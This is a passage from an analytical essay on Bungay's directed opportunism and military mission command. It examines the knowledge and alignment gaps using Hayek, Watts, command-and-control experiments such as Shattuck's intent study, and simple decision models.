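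One gap can also have several causes, so naming the gap, like naming friction, does not identify the cause. A branch manager who fails to follow an instruction may have misread it, may be too overworked to carry it out, or may dislike it. Watts names "human beings and their purposes" as a source of friction, but the entry he draws from it covers only physical and cognitive limits, so dislike has no clear place on his list. Bungay's attention to interests is an improvement, especially for companies, where people compete for budgets and bonuses.

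### Why people ask for more detail

Bungay argues that people respond to all three gaps by seeking more detail. They look for more detailed information when they lack knowledge, issue more detailed instructions when others aren't doing what they want, and impose more detailed controls when the results disappoint them. Cranfield University's *Book Review* (2018) quotes his explanation that uncertainty about the facts makes people uncomfortable, so they try to get rid of it.

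He thinks these responses make the problem worse. For example, a sales region might miss its target, and head office might respond by asking for longer reports, adding rules about discounts and holding review meetings every two weeks instead of every month. The sales staff then spend more time on reports and less with customers. They also feel that head office does not trust them to use their initiative, an effect that CustomerThink's *Book Recommendation* mentions in summarising the argument. They start to refer decisions upwards, so senior managers have more decisions to make about situations they know less well. These decisions come late, the region misses its target again, and head office responds with still more detail.

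Parts of this loop do occur. *The Secrets to Successful Strategy Execution* (Neilson, Martin and Powers, 2008) describes a consumer goods company whose middle managers spent 40 per cent of their time justifying themselves and reporting upwards, or questioning their subordinates' tactical decisions. But extra control makes matters worse only if it widens the gaps more than it narrows them. A ten-minute check on large discounts, for example, may prevent a very expensive mistake.

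Neilson and colleagues' work is poor support for a general rule against detail, because another of their cases is evidence against such a rule.

At a financial services firm, salespeople kept agreeing customised deals that cost more than they brought in. Management standardised the back-office work on such deals, including risk assessment, and gave the salespeople tools that showed what each deal would cost. Profitability improved after the firm added this information and procedure.

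Bungay accepts that detailed planning and control work in a stable environment, where managers can gather information, supervise people and measure results until they get what they want. In one passage of the book, he claims that asking for more detail in unstable conditions makes the problem worse. In another, he makes the more defensible claim that it "usually" does.

### Directed opportunism

Bungay calls his business version of mission command *directed opportunism*. Judging by the contents list at Barnes & Noble, the tenth anniversary edition uses the term "leading through intent". The approach has three principles, one for each gap, and the first two come largely from Moltke's guidance of 1869.

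| Gap | Usual reaction | Bungay's principle | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | More detailed information | Decide what really matters | Plan no further than one can foresee, and state an intent |
| Alignment | More detailed instructions | Get the message across | Say what to achieve and why, then ask for a backbrief |
| Effects | More detailed controls | Give people space and support | Let people adapt their actions within boundaries |

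Bungay considers the first principle the hardest, because stating a clear intent requires choosing what matters most, which a list of targets does not. His test is whether subordinates can use the intent to make trade-offs. Suppose a company wants 5 per cent sales growth and a 15 per cent margin. A salesperson can win a large order that would raise growth to 6 per cent but cut the margin to 12 per cent. She can't tell whether to accept it unless she knows which target matters more, and more detail about either target wouldn't help her decide.

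Bungay (2011), in *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy*, turns the principles into a briefing with five steps. A team states its intent, revises it in light of the company's situation, chooses measures, defines the tasks and sets the boundaries. He illustrates this with Joe, who runs a product development group in Asia with more than 250 products in its pipeline. The group's first draft of its intent includes helping to "aggressively grow our revenues", which nobody could do in that market. After working out what the two levels above them want, they settle on delivering the critical products faster, so that the sales channels can stop the loss of market share by the end of the year. They then notice that nobody is responsible for deciding which products are critical.

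Joe's bonus depends partly on how many new products he delivers, so he would gain by finishing the easiest ones first. He promises to renegotiate the group's targets. Otherwise, the company would have paid people to do something other than what the new intent required.

The third principle retains some control. Bungay wants boundaries wide enough for people to make their own decisions, but narrow enough that one mistake doesn't lead to disaster. His examples include never compromising safety for growth, and maximising sales without letting the net margin fall below 4 per cent. Salespeople must respect that minimum margin but are free to make their own decisions above it.

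### Alignment and autonomy

Bungay credits Moltke with seeing that autonomy and alignment are separate dimensions. People can agree closely on what to achieve and why, and still be free to choose what to do and how. In Bungay's words, "the more alignment you have, the more autonomy you can grant." Most managers instead picture a single scale with autonomy at one end and alignment at the other. When subordinates act independently and get in each other's way, these managers conclude that subordinates have too much autonomy and move back towards alignment.

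Part of this is true by definition, since agreeing on a goal does not in itself remove anyone's choice of how to reach it. The more substantial claim is that agreement makes it safer to give people that choice. A small constructed model can show when it does.

Suppose either head office or a branch manager can set a price, and the cost of a wrong price grows with the square of the error. Head office cannot see local conditions. Its guesses are right on average but have a standard deviation of σ around the best price, so its expected cost is σ². The manager can see the best price but sets hers *b* away from it, because she misunderstands the company's aim or has a different one. Her freedom may also impose a cost *c* on the rest of the company, which can no longer predict what she will charge. Head office should let her decide if:

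b² + c < σ²

Suppose σ is 4, so head office's expected cost is 16. If *b* is 5 and *c* is zero, the manager's cost is 25 and head office should set the price. If a discussion of the company's purpose reduces *b* to 2, her cost falls to 4 and she should set the price. Bungay has this case in mind, and it depends on the manager knowing more than head office. If σ were only 1, head office should still set the price after the discussion.

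Now suppose that unpredictable prices cost the company 20, because large customers play the branches off against each other. Head office should then set the price even if the manager agrees with it completely and *b* is zero. Bungay partly answers this in *How Mission Command Solves The Strategy–Execution Gap*, an episode of the Strategy Meets Reality Podcast, where he argues that people who share an intent can expect their colleagues to respond to events in similar ways, which would reduce *c*. That may be enough for two sales teams, but an artillery battery and the infantry advancing behind its fire need to agree on the minute.

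A trade-off also remains when people want the same scarce resource, as one of Bungay's own cases shows. The chief executive of a technology company told all staff that a new platform took priority over revenue growth whenever the two conflicted. A country manager then asked for engineers for a few months to deal with a client's problem. A manager on the platform project refused, citing the chief executive's statement, which settled the matter in a five-minute phone call. The client accepted a temporary solution, and the new products arrived on time.

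The clear intent avoided a long argument and probably saved a good deal of money. But it let the platform manager refuse to lend engineers, so the country manager was no longer free to borrow them. More alignment helped the company decide faster, but it didn't give everyone more autonomy.

### Taylor's premises

Bungay argues against Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. He attributes three premises to Taylor: that planners can in principle know everything they need to know, that some people should plan and others should do the work, and that there is one right way to do it. If all three were true, the usual reactions to the gaps would make sense. More information would complete the plan, more instructions would convey it to the workers, and more controls would keep them to the right way. Bungay believes most large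 companies still budget, set targets and manage performance as if the premises were true, partly because managers don't know what else to do.

The premises do hold for some work. Taylor studied repetitive tasks such as loading pig iron onto railway wagons, and in his 2011 article Bungay credits Taylor's methods with greatly improving efficiency. In the podcast Bungay is much harsher, accusing Taylor of inventing the pig-iron figures, but he still says the approach worked very well for Henry Ford's Model T. Ford's engineers had helped make the premises true by building one model in one colour, which removed most of the variation that would have required a worker's judgement.

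Bungay mentions other exceptions. Fast-jet pilots who skip their procedures and checks soon die, and tax offices and insurers need people who follow due process. The same job can also call for both approaches. When a Royal Marines corporal is ordered to form a roadblock, everyone in his section knows the drill, so no officer has to supervise them, but no drill covers what to do if the enemy appears unexpectedly on their flank. The choice between Taylor and Moltke therefore depends on the task, even within one organisation.

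### The evidence for the model

Bungay's historical evidence is the record of the Prussian and German armies. In a summary of the book that Kennard posted as *Executing strategy*, he writes that their methods grew out of practical experience and experimentation, "so they work". Their victories don't establish this, because these armies also had carefully selected officers, long training and a strong general staff, any of which might explain the victories. The British, who by Bungay's account did not use mission command in the desert, beat Rommel at El Alamein in 1942. They had far more tanks and better supplies, so the battle hardly refutes Bungay, but the German victories may also owe something to advantages other than mission command.

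His other main source is his own consulting. He told the podcast's host that learning the method takes effort but is always worth it, adding "I think I haven't had a failure yet." He may well be right about his clients, but they had chosen the method, he judged the results himself, and he offers no comparison with similar companies that did something else. He also told Acumen that a few people are "scared out of their wits" by the approach because they want exact instructions, which limits how far down an organisation it can go. The story of Joe, which he describes as "stitched together" from his experience, is fiction, so it explains the method but doesn't test it.

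Bungay's summary cites a survey of 125,000 managers, most of whom denied that their companies quickly turned important decisions into action. Neilson and colleagues actually collected 125,000 online profiles from employees of more than 1,000 organisations, and only about a quarter were executives. In three out of five organisations, a majority gave the negative answer. This is decent evidence that many employees think their organisations are bad at execution, but it does not show why.

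The three consultants who ran the survey mostly blame unclear responsibility for decisions and poor flows of information. In organisations that were strong at execution, 71 per cent of people said that everyone had a good idea of which decisions they were responsible for, compared with 32 per cent in weak ones. Important information about competitors reached headquarters quickly, according to 77 per cent of people in strong organisations and 45 per cent in weak ones. The first result fits Bungay's model well. The second suggests that headquarters can have too little information as well as too much. Neither result establishes a cause, because people who think highly of their employer will tend to rate it well on every question.

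One case in the same article supports Bungay more directly. In the early 1980s, the equipment maker Caterpillar set prices at its headquarters in Peoria, Illinois, and its sales representatives kept losing orders to its rival Komatsu. The company lost a million dollars a day in 1983 and 1984. It later let its business units set their own prices and design their own products, while judging them all by return on assets, and it recovered. The units had high autonomy and a common aim, but the company changed so much at once that nobody can say how much the delegation contributed to the recovery.

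Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Air Commodore Parton of the Royal Air Force, in his review *The Art of Action*, praises the book's scholarship and explanations but notes, as Bungay himself does, that much of it is "not hugely original". The Cranfield review is more enthusiastic, but the reviewer was already using Bungay's ideas with customers. David Hurst, in *Closing Implementation Gaps* for strategy+business, accepts Bungay's diagnosis but has more doubts about his remedies. Hurst finds it less clear how directed opportunism works in management, and considers the invented management meetings the least satisfactory part of the book. They suggest to him that a company would have to train its staff as rigorously as Toyota or the German general staff did, which involves much more than learning to write a clear intent.

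## The knowledge gap: when more information helps and when it does not

Bungay advises planners who lack knowledge to decide what matters instead of collecting more data. Whether that is good advice depends on which facts are missing. In the example of the hill and the bridge, an engineer could have inspected the bridge the day before and found it too weak for the battalion's vehicles. The commander needed that fact, and no statement of intent would have been as useful. But nobody could have told him then where the enemy would go after losing the hill, because the enemy had not decided yet.

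Planners lack facts partly because knowledge is scattered among people and places, so nobody has all of it. Knowledge also goes out of date while it is being passed on, and some of it does not exist until the action starts.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of scattered knowledge in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which argues against central economic planning. Hayek wrote that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but that much of the knowledge that matters concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that will be gone next week. Such knowledge rarely reaches a central office in usable form, because statistics combine things whose differences matter to the decision.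 Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

He then acknowledged that the man on the spot knows too little about everything else, which is a difficulty for his own conclusion. In a market, prices give that man much of the information he lacks. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why the price rose.

Armies have no such prices. If our captain moves her company to a ridge upstream, she has no running measure of how much the move harms A Company. The commander's intent and the boundary at the railway partly substitute for one, but both date from when he wrote the order, whereas a price can change by the hour. Hayek's argument therefore supports delegation less strongly in an army than in a market.

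Watts applies the argument to war, using Hayek's later writings. He stresses that information is scattered over time as well as space. People discover some of what they know only when they face a particular choice, and the results of that choice depend on what others do later. He illustrates this with "Mitochondrial Eve", the most recent woman from whom everyone alive today descends through an unbroken line of mothers. Nobody could have identified her in her lifetime, even with complete information about everyone then living, because her status depended on whose descendants would survive.

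His best military example comes from the end of the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition wanted to know whether it had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard's heavy forces to stop Iraq from threatening its neighbours again. Experts were still arguing about this in 1993. The answer came in October 1994, when Guard units deployed to threaten Kuwait again, with tanks that had escaped destruction. Better satellite images might have shown how many tanks survived in 1991, but not what Iraq would do with them three years later.

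Another of his examples fits Hayek's argument less well. In December 1990 Iraq prepared to use biological weapons against the coalition, which learned of this only in 1995, after some of Saddam Hussein's closest associates defected. Orders that gave pilots more freedom would not have helped, because Iraq hid these preparations during the war and a pilot over Baghdad knew no more about them than headquarters did.

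Where subordinates do know more than headquarters, they often cannot put all of it into a report. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot fully explain, such as how they recognise a friend's face. Watts gives the military example of aircrew who have flown together for a long time and can sense how the others will react in an unexpected fight. Since longer reports would not capture this knowledge, headquarters can instead keep crews together and let them make the decisions that depend on it.

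### How quickly reports go out of date

A simple model shows what delay does to a report. Suppose enemy guns move often enough that half of them have left any given position after *h* hours, and that a gun is equally likely to move at any moment. The chance that a gun is still where a patrol saw it *t* hours ago is then:

2^(−t/h)

Suppose a patrol reports a gun, and the chance that the gun is still there halves every two hours. The report takes an hour to reach headquarters, the staff takes an hour to decide, and the order takes an hour to come back. By then the chance that the gun is still there is 35 per cent. If the patrol leader acts on what he saw within ten minutes, it is 94 per cent. A perfect radio network would remove the two hours of transmission, but the staff would still take an hour to decide, and the chance would be 71 per cent.

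In the model, delay doesn't matter when the thing being reported barely changes. The bridge's strength probably changes very little in a month, so a report on it is as useful on Thursday as on Monday, and headquarters can take its time.

How planners should handle a missing fact therefore depends on where it can be found and how long it stays true. If someone can gather it in time, planners should send them to get it. If only the executor (whoever carries out the plan) will be able to see it, planners should explain the purpose and leave the decision to the executor. If nobody can know it yet, more reporting or more freedom for the executor will not reveal it, so planners have to postpone the decision or prepare for more than one answer.

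### A fork in the road

Suppose a unit has to reach a town and the road forks on the way. Only one branch is open. Arriving quickly is worth 100 points, and taking the blocked branch is worth nothing. From its maps, headquarters has a 0.6 chance of picking the right branch. It could wait for reconnaissance, which would raise the chance to 0.8, but the delay would cut the value of arriving to 70. Or it could let the unit choose at the fork, where the unit judges correctly nine times in ten. The expected values are:

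- headquarters chooses now: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- headquarters waits for reconnaissance: 0.8 × 70 = 56
- the unit chooses at the fork: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Waiting for the reconnaissance makes the expected result slightly worse, even though the information is accurate and relevant. The better odds add 20 points (0.2 × 100), while the delay takes away 24 (0.8 × 30). Headquarters should wait only if arriving late is worth more than 75 points. Even a perfect report that arrived at once would be worth no more than 40 points, since it could only raise the expected value from 60 to 100.

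Letting the unit choose is clearly better because the unit can see the fork and loses no points by looking. Either condition can fail. In fog, the unit may do no better than a coin toss. If the vehicles need fuel along the way, headquarters can leave the choice open only by stocking both branches, which loses, say, 40 points.

| Situation | Headquarters chooses now | Headquarters waits | Unit chooses at the fork |
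|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60 | 56 | 90 |
| Fog at the fork, so the unit is right half the time | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Clear view, but both branches need fuel (cost 40) | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| Fog at the fork, and waiting cuts the prize only to 90 | 60 | 72 | 50 |

Headquarters should decide in the last three rows. In the very last row, it should gather more information first, which is the reaction Bungay warns against.

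The advantage of letting the unit decide also depends on how bad a mistake is. If the unit can turn round at a roadblock and still arrive late for 50 points, choosing now is worth 80 points and choosing at the fork is worth 95, so the advantage falls from 30 points to 15.

### Experiments on information overload

The calculation assumes that headquarters makes good use of what it learns, but several experiments suggest that people often don't. Omodei and colleagues, who worked with simulated firefighting, proposed in 2005 that people in charge tend to overuse available resources, including information, even when they lack the attention to handle it all.

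Marusich and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*, tested a similar worry directly. In their first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory each directed four units around a map to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and the player received one, five or nine text reports of its location. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a wrong report was off by only one square. A player who read reports placing a target at C7 and C9 could therefore work out that it was at C8.

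The extra reports did not help. Players took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers also ran a computer model that combined the reports perfectly, and it was much faster with five or nine reports than with one. So the reports contained useful information, but the players could not extract it while also moving their units.

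This is good evidence that relevant information can fail to help, but weaker evidence that more information does harm, since a study of 24 players could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers expect that people could benefit from much more information in a simple task without time pressure. A planner with a week to prepare is closer to that situation than to that of a player with a new target every 15 seconds.

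In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students took part, with one partner reading intelligence reports and the other moving the units. In some pairs, both partners could see all the information, while in the others each saw only what was meant for their own role. Sharing everything had no significant effect on speed, but it lowered players' ratings of their understanding of the situation (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and their trust in their partner (3.42 against 3.76). Seeing a partner's information may encourage people to second-guess that partner.

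The reports in this version came from two sources, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The screen either labelled the sources correctly, gave no labels or swapped the labels. Players captured a target in 11.2 seconds with correct labels, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped ones. Only the swapped labels made a statistically clear difference, so a false belief about which source to trust slowed players more than not knowing which to trust.

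Marusich and colleagues also describe earlier studies outside the military. In one, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Those who could ask for any or all of several extra forecasts did worse than those who received a fixed set. In another, people used four, six or eight indicators to predict whether firms were heading for financial trouble. About a third of the participants in that study showed signs of overload, ignoring some indicators and deciding less consistently.

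The results of an experiment for the US Army were much more favourable to information. Smith (2011), in *Nett Warrior C3Conflict Experiment*, tested a simulated version of Nett Warrior, a wireless system that gives leaders of foot soldiers a live digital map of friendly positions and planned movements. Soldiers at Fort Benning played 30 missions as a squad leader and two team leaders. All three had the map in some missions, while in others only the squad leader had it and the team leaders could see only what was in their line of sight. Smith made 18 predictions that squads would do better when everyone had the map. The results supported ten of them, and squads did not do better on any measure when the team leaders lacked the map.

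The comparison may slightly overstate the equipment's benefit, because the simulation deliberately gave team leaders little information when they had no map, and the measures were mostly of coordination, such as how long a squad leader took to pass on a changed order. Even so, the evidence is hard to dismiss, because ten of the 18 results favored the equipment and none went against it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Marusich's first players received lines of text and had to combine them in their heads, while Smith's soldiers saw a map on which software had already placed everyone. In the paired experiment, sharing gave people information for their partner's job, whereas Smith's team leaders received what they needed for their own. Moltke's rule about what to put in an order would also be a decent rule for what to put on a screen. Smith also argues that the map gave team leaders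 more autonomy, since they could find their own way without the squad leader directing every move. More information came with more freedom here because it went down the chain of command instead of up.

### Will sensors and networks close the gap?

In the 1990s some American officers predicted that future commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts wrote largely in answer to such claims. He accepts that technology may gather much of the knowledge that is scattered across space and can be put into a database. But he argues that friction will last because some knowledge is tacit, some will come only from later events, and the people who have to use any of it have limits.

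He illustrates those limits with the last night of the 1991 ground war. The American VII Corps failed to take a road junction near Safwan that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, wanted, and it effectively stopped at 0130 although the offensive ran until 0800. Key people had slept little for four days, and higher headquarters had become mistaken about where some units were. Richard Swain, the US Third Army's historian, blamed fatigue and recalled a historian's observation that the men of the Army of Northern Virginia in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days but would crack on the fifth.

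Watts makes a strong case that friction will not disappear, but his doubt that technology can greatly reduce it is less convincing. One of the tired corps's problems that night was not knowing where its own units were. A live map of friendly positions addresses that problem, though not the need for sleep. Since nobody can measure friction, neither Watts nor the optimists can show how much would remain.

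Later writers have mostly moved from asking whether technology removes friction to asking what new friction it creates. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that new sensors, networks, autonomous systems and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones. In Gardner's view, technology can relieve human limitations and uncertainty but also brings new sources of unpredictability. Carlson and Gurantz (2022), in *Clausewitz in Space*, call such exchanges "frictional tradeoffs". They identify four sources of friction in military space operations. One is reliance on complex technology, which is also one of the main ways to deal with the other three.

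Some of the new friction comes from people's trust in their instruments. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that armies increasingly fight a flat, digital picture of the enemy. It recalls the sensors that American forces used in Laos during the Vietnam War, which were only mildly effective and easy to fool. *Analysis of the Applicability of Clausewitzian Friction Theory in Modern Hybrid Warfare* (Knežević, 2025) cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. For months Iranian engineers could not explain why their centrifuges kept failing or be sure that the data on their control systems was genuine. They were in much the same position as the players with swapped labels, who would have done better with no labels.

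The war in Ukraine ought to be the best test of whether more information reduces friction, since both sides watch the front with large numbers of drones. Knežević finds many kinds of friction there, including disinformation, Russian supply problems early in the war, rigid hierarchies that slowed adaptation, and sophisticated weapons that struggled against cheap drones. The list is plausible but includes no measurements, and the supply problems would have been familiar to Clausewitz. The list shows that friction persists in a war full of sensors, as Watts had already shown for the 1991 Gulf War, but not whether the sensors have reduced it.

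The foreword to Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026), an issue that includes work on Ukraine, claims more specifically that AI, autonomous systems and drones are "compressing decision cycles". If so, fast networks lose part of their benefit. In the model of the enemy guns, the chance that a report is still true depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If drones halve the time a report takes to produce an order but also make guns move twice as often to survive, that chance is unchanged. A side gains only if it shortens its own delay proportionally more than it shortens the life of its information. That is a reason both to buy the network and to let people near the guns act on what they see.

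### Planning no further than one can foresee

Money and delegation can reduce delay and dispersal. For facts that nobody can know yet, Bungay turns to Moltke's rule of planning no further than circumstances allow one to foresee. The rule has little downside when preparation is quick. For example, a captain who will learn at the fork which road is open loses nothing by leaving the choice out of tonight's plan.

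A lack of information does much more harm when preparations take longer than a commander can see ahead. Suppose a division may need bridging equipment that takes three days to bring up, but its commander can foresee events only one day ahead. If she waits until she knows she needs it, it will arrive two days late. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance she will need it, that having it would then be worth 50 points, and that tying up the trucks to move it would subtract 10. The expected benefit is 15 points, which is more than the 10 subtracted, so she should order the equipment now, even though the trucks will probably have been used for nothing.

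In the preface to his 2004 edition, Watts borrows Hayek's term *pattern prediction* for a forecast of the general features of an outcome without its details. The commander may be able to predict that the division will have to cross some river this week, but not which one or where. That is enough for her to start moving the equipment towards the front and to train the engineers who will build the bridge, without having to plan the crossing as well.

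Leaving the details open has drawbacks, as the fuel at the fork did. Nobody else can use the trucks, and the artillery cannot prepare to cover a crossing until somebody chooses the place. At some point, the harm from another day of waiting outweighs the value of what the commander is likely to learn, and she has to pick a river on the evidence she has. The equipment has to be in Monday's orders because it takes three days to arrive, but the choice of crossing can wait until Wednesday night.

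## The alignment gap: whether stating the intent makes people act on it

Suppose that in the example of the hill and the bridge, the battalion commander reaches the river at 0600, the enemy still holds the hill, and he cannot tell from there why. The captain may have thought the commander wanted a lookout post, and set one up on a lower slope. She may have understood him but lacked the ammunition, or the training in night attacks, to reach the summit. Or she may have decided that a bridge was not worth the lives of thirty soldiers.

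Bungay's remedy for the alignment gap is to say what to achieve and why, which directly addresses only misunderstanding. A captain without ammunition still has to be supplied, and a company that has never attacked at night still has to practise. Stating the purpose can also help a little with willingness, because a good reason may win over a reluctant captain. It probably won't help much if her next promotion depends on keeping casualties low, in which case the army has to change what it rewards.

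Suppose the chances that a subordinate understands an order, is able to carry it out and is willing to do so are each 80 per cent, and independent of one another. The superior then gets what he wanted 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). If he explains himself so well that nobody ever misunderstands him, the figure rises only to 64 per cent (0.8²).

### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the US Military Academy, tested whether subordinates act on a stated intent when their orders no longer fit. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes the experiment, which involved four active-duty combat battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The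 four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write orders for their companies, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the whole exercise was practice in writing orders.

An investigator read all the orders and, for each battalion, invented two situations that the orders did not cover. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their tasks, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they succeeded more easily than anyone expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers thought the battalion commander's intent gave enough information to deal with both.

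Each battalion commander first said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then faced the same situations and thought aloud on videotape. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his intent.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two situations, giving 32 cases. The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 of them, or 53 per cent, but the researchers rejected six of these. In three, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information he had. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because he was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

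The successful company commanders began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful commanders generally did not mention the intent. Some kept to their assigned task even though a major event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the battalion's aim. A few would not act until they had more information, and others ignored the information they had. One chose a manoeuvre that he had no time to complete.

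That last officer may have known exactly what his superior wanted. He needed to know more about tactics, which a better statement of intent would not have taught him. The simulation was unlikely to reveal unwillingness to act, because nobody in it risked his life or his soldiers' lives.

The 34 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 32 cases were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because each company commander supplied two cases and four company commanders shared each superior, so the cases were not independent.

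In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), the Canadian defence researcher Keith Stewart objects to the experiment's standard of success. In his reading, the battalion commanders compared each response with the action they had expected and did not ask whether it served their intent. But different actions can serve the same intent. Counting the three responses that were "along the right lines" as matches gives 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent, and some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected may have been acceptable too. Stewart describes a proposed method that avoids this problem. It asks the senior commander only whether a subordinate's orders make the best use of the available forces to serve the senior commander's intent.

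The researchers were right to exclude the three lucky matches, though. Those officers did what their superior wanted without understanding why, so their actions alone would have shown no gap.

The experiment also had no comparison group whose orders lacked an intent statement, so it shows that stating the intent often fails to produce the expected action, but not that officers would have done as well without it. The successful officers used the statement, which suggests that it was some help, although better officers may be more likely to consult it.

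### Where the intent was lost

Shattuck divides the process into four stages, and problems occurred at all of them. The senior commander formulates and communicates the intent, and the subordinate interprets and implements it.

The most common fault in how commanders formulated their intent was including too much method. The army taught them to state the purpose, the method and the end state, and in the experiment the method was often very specific. Shattuck and Woods distinguish between a path, which is a series of steps, and a state, which is the condition to reach. A subordinate can follow a path until something unforeseen blocks it, but then he can't use it to decide where else to go.

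Shattuck describes a brigade commander at a training centre in California who was proud of his intent statements. One of them explained at length where each unit should move and which enemy force it should destroy. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify his unit's mission. The brigade commander pointed to one task and said that unless the battalion got it right, another force could not get through. His spoken explanation was a much better intent statement than the written one. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words, and few people could remember the longest during a battle.

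Communication failed between some battalion and company commanders because they understood standard military terms differently. A company commander could follow the wording of an order and still do something his superior had not meant, and neither would notice until it happened.

Intent is difficult to interpret because the commander explains it in one situation and the subordinate has to apply it later in another. If the battle goes according to plan, nobody needs to consult the intent. Shattuck complained that army schools gave officers practice in writing intent statements but almost none in the other three stages.

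At the implementation stage, poor tactical knowledge caused intent to be lost, as with the officer who ran out of time. Shattuck and Woods do not count the failures at each stage, but interpretation was probably the weakest stage if the statements did contain enough information and most of the unsuccessful officers never referred to them. Company commanders who had served under their superiors for longer did not clearly do better. Their time together ranged from a week to 21 months, but with 16 people, only a very strong relation would have shown up.

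### Tests with larger groups

Other experiments measured understanding more narrowly, by asking people to judge whether statements about the commander's intent were true or false. Stewart's chapter reviews several of them. Andrew Leggatt tested more than 100 staff in a headquarters spread over several countries. Each day for four days, they judged six statements that the exercise commander had helped to write. In a separate analysis, Philip Farrell put their accuracy at 70 per cent. People who knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get the same score, since guessing gets half of such questions right.

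Staff whose teams were organisationally close to the commander scored higher, entirely because they were better at rejecting false statements, which meant recognising what he did not want. All teams were about equally good at recognising what he wanted. Stewart suggests that this is because orders concentrate on what a commander wants, so people have to learn what he does not want by dealing with him. Staff at sites in non-English-speaking countries also scored lower but were just as confident in their answers, so asking people whether they have understood is a poor check.

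In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) tested whether better communications equipment helps, using a simulated peace-enforcement mission run mainly by officers from Singapore. The first group had text chat, email and a shared drive. The second had video conferencing, internet calls, and maps and documents that several people could edit at once. According to Stewart, the first group was better at telling true statements from false ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

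In the first group, 67 per cent had served in peacekeeping or similar operations before, compared with 18 per cent of those in the second group who answered the question. That difference alone could explain the result, even if the extra tools did not get in the way.

None of these experiments compared two wordings of the same intent. The advice to describe the desired end state instead of the steps to reach it is plausible, but it rests on Shattuck and Woods's diagnosis of what went wrong in four battalions.

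There is slightly more evidence on training. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, developed a folding card that helps a leader run short discussions in the field. The leader describes a scenario and asks a "what if" question. The subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader explains whether that fits the intent. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, the discussions lasted 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to their leader's afterwards, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

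The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers formed some teams by grouping officers at random and having one play the company commander. An hour's conversation about almost anything might have brought the answers of people in these teams closer together. Unlike Shattuck, the researchers did not test what the soldiers would do when surprised. Shattuck proposed turning his own experiment into a training exercise, in which the commander and each subordinate watch the recordings together and discuss where their reasoning differed. This method seems more promising because it lets officers practise the stage at which most of those in his experiment seem to have failed.

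### What a usable intent contains

One sample scenario from Orvis and colleagues opens with the intent "Mission first. People always." A soldier who has to choose between the mission and the people can use it to justify either choice.

Such a statement fails Bungay's test that an intent must settle trade-offs. So do the two targets of his salesperson, whose large order would bring 6 per cent growth instead of 5 but a margin of 12 per cent instead of 15. Whether she should take it depends on facts that the targets leave out. Suppose she sold 100 last year and, without the order, will sell only 80 this year, at a margin of 15 per cent:

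| | Sales | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the order | 80 | 12.00 | 15% |
| The order itself | 26 | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| With the order | 106 | 12.72 | 12% |

The order raises both sales and profit but takes her below the margin target. To decide whether to accept it, she needs to know what the target is for. She should accept if the company wants to earn as much as it can this year, but refuse if it wants to protect its prices, because other customers will soon hear about the discount and ask for the same. If her manager had only ranked the targets, telling her that margin comes before growth, she would have refused the order even if the company wanted to earn as much as it could this year.

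Bungay's five-step briefing is a way to produce an intent that passes this test. Joe's group in Asia chose the company's market share as a measure. They could not control it, but protecting it was their reason for delivering critical products faster. If the share kept falling even when they delivered on time, they would know that something was wrong with their plan. The group also marked one of its tasks, faster development, as the *main effort*, the one to cut last. If Joe lost staff mid-year, he would move engineers into development from other work.

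The last step, setting boundaries, does the most to settle trade-offs. The group could optimise only one of time, cost and quality, so it chose time and set minimum standards for cost and quality. If Bungay's minimum margin of 4 per cent were the only limit on maximising sales, the salesperson could accept the large order without asking anyone.

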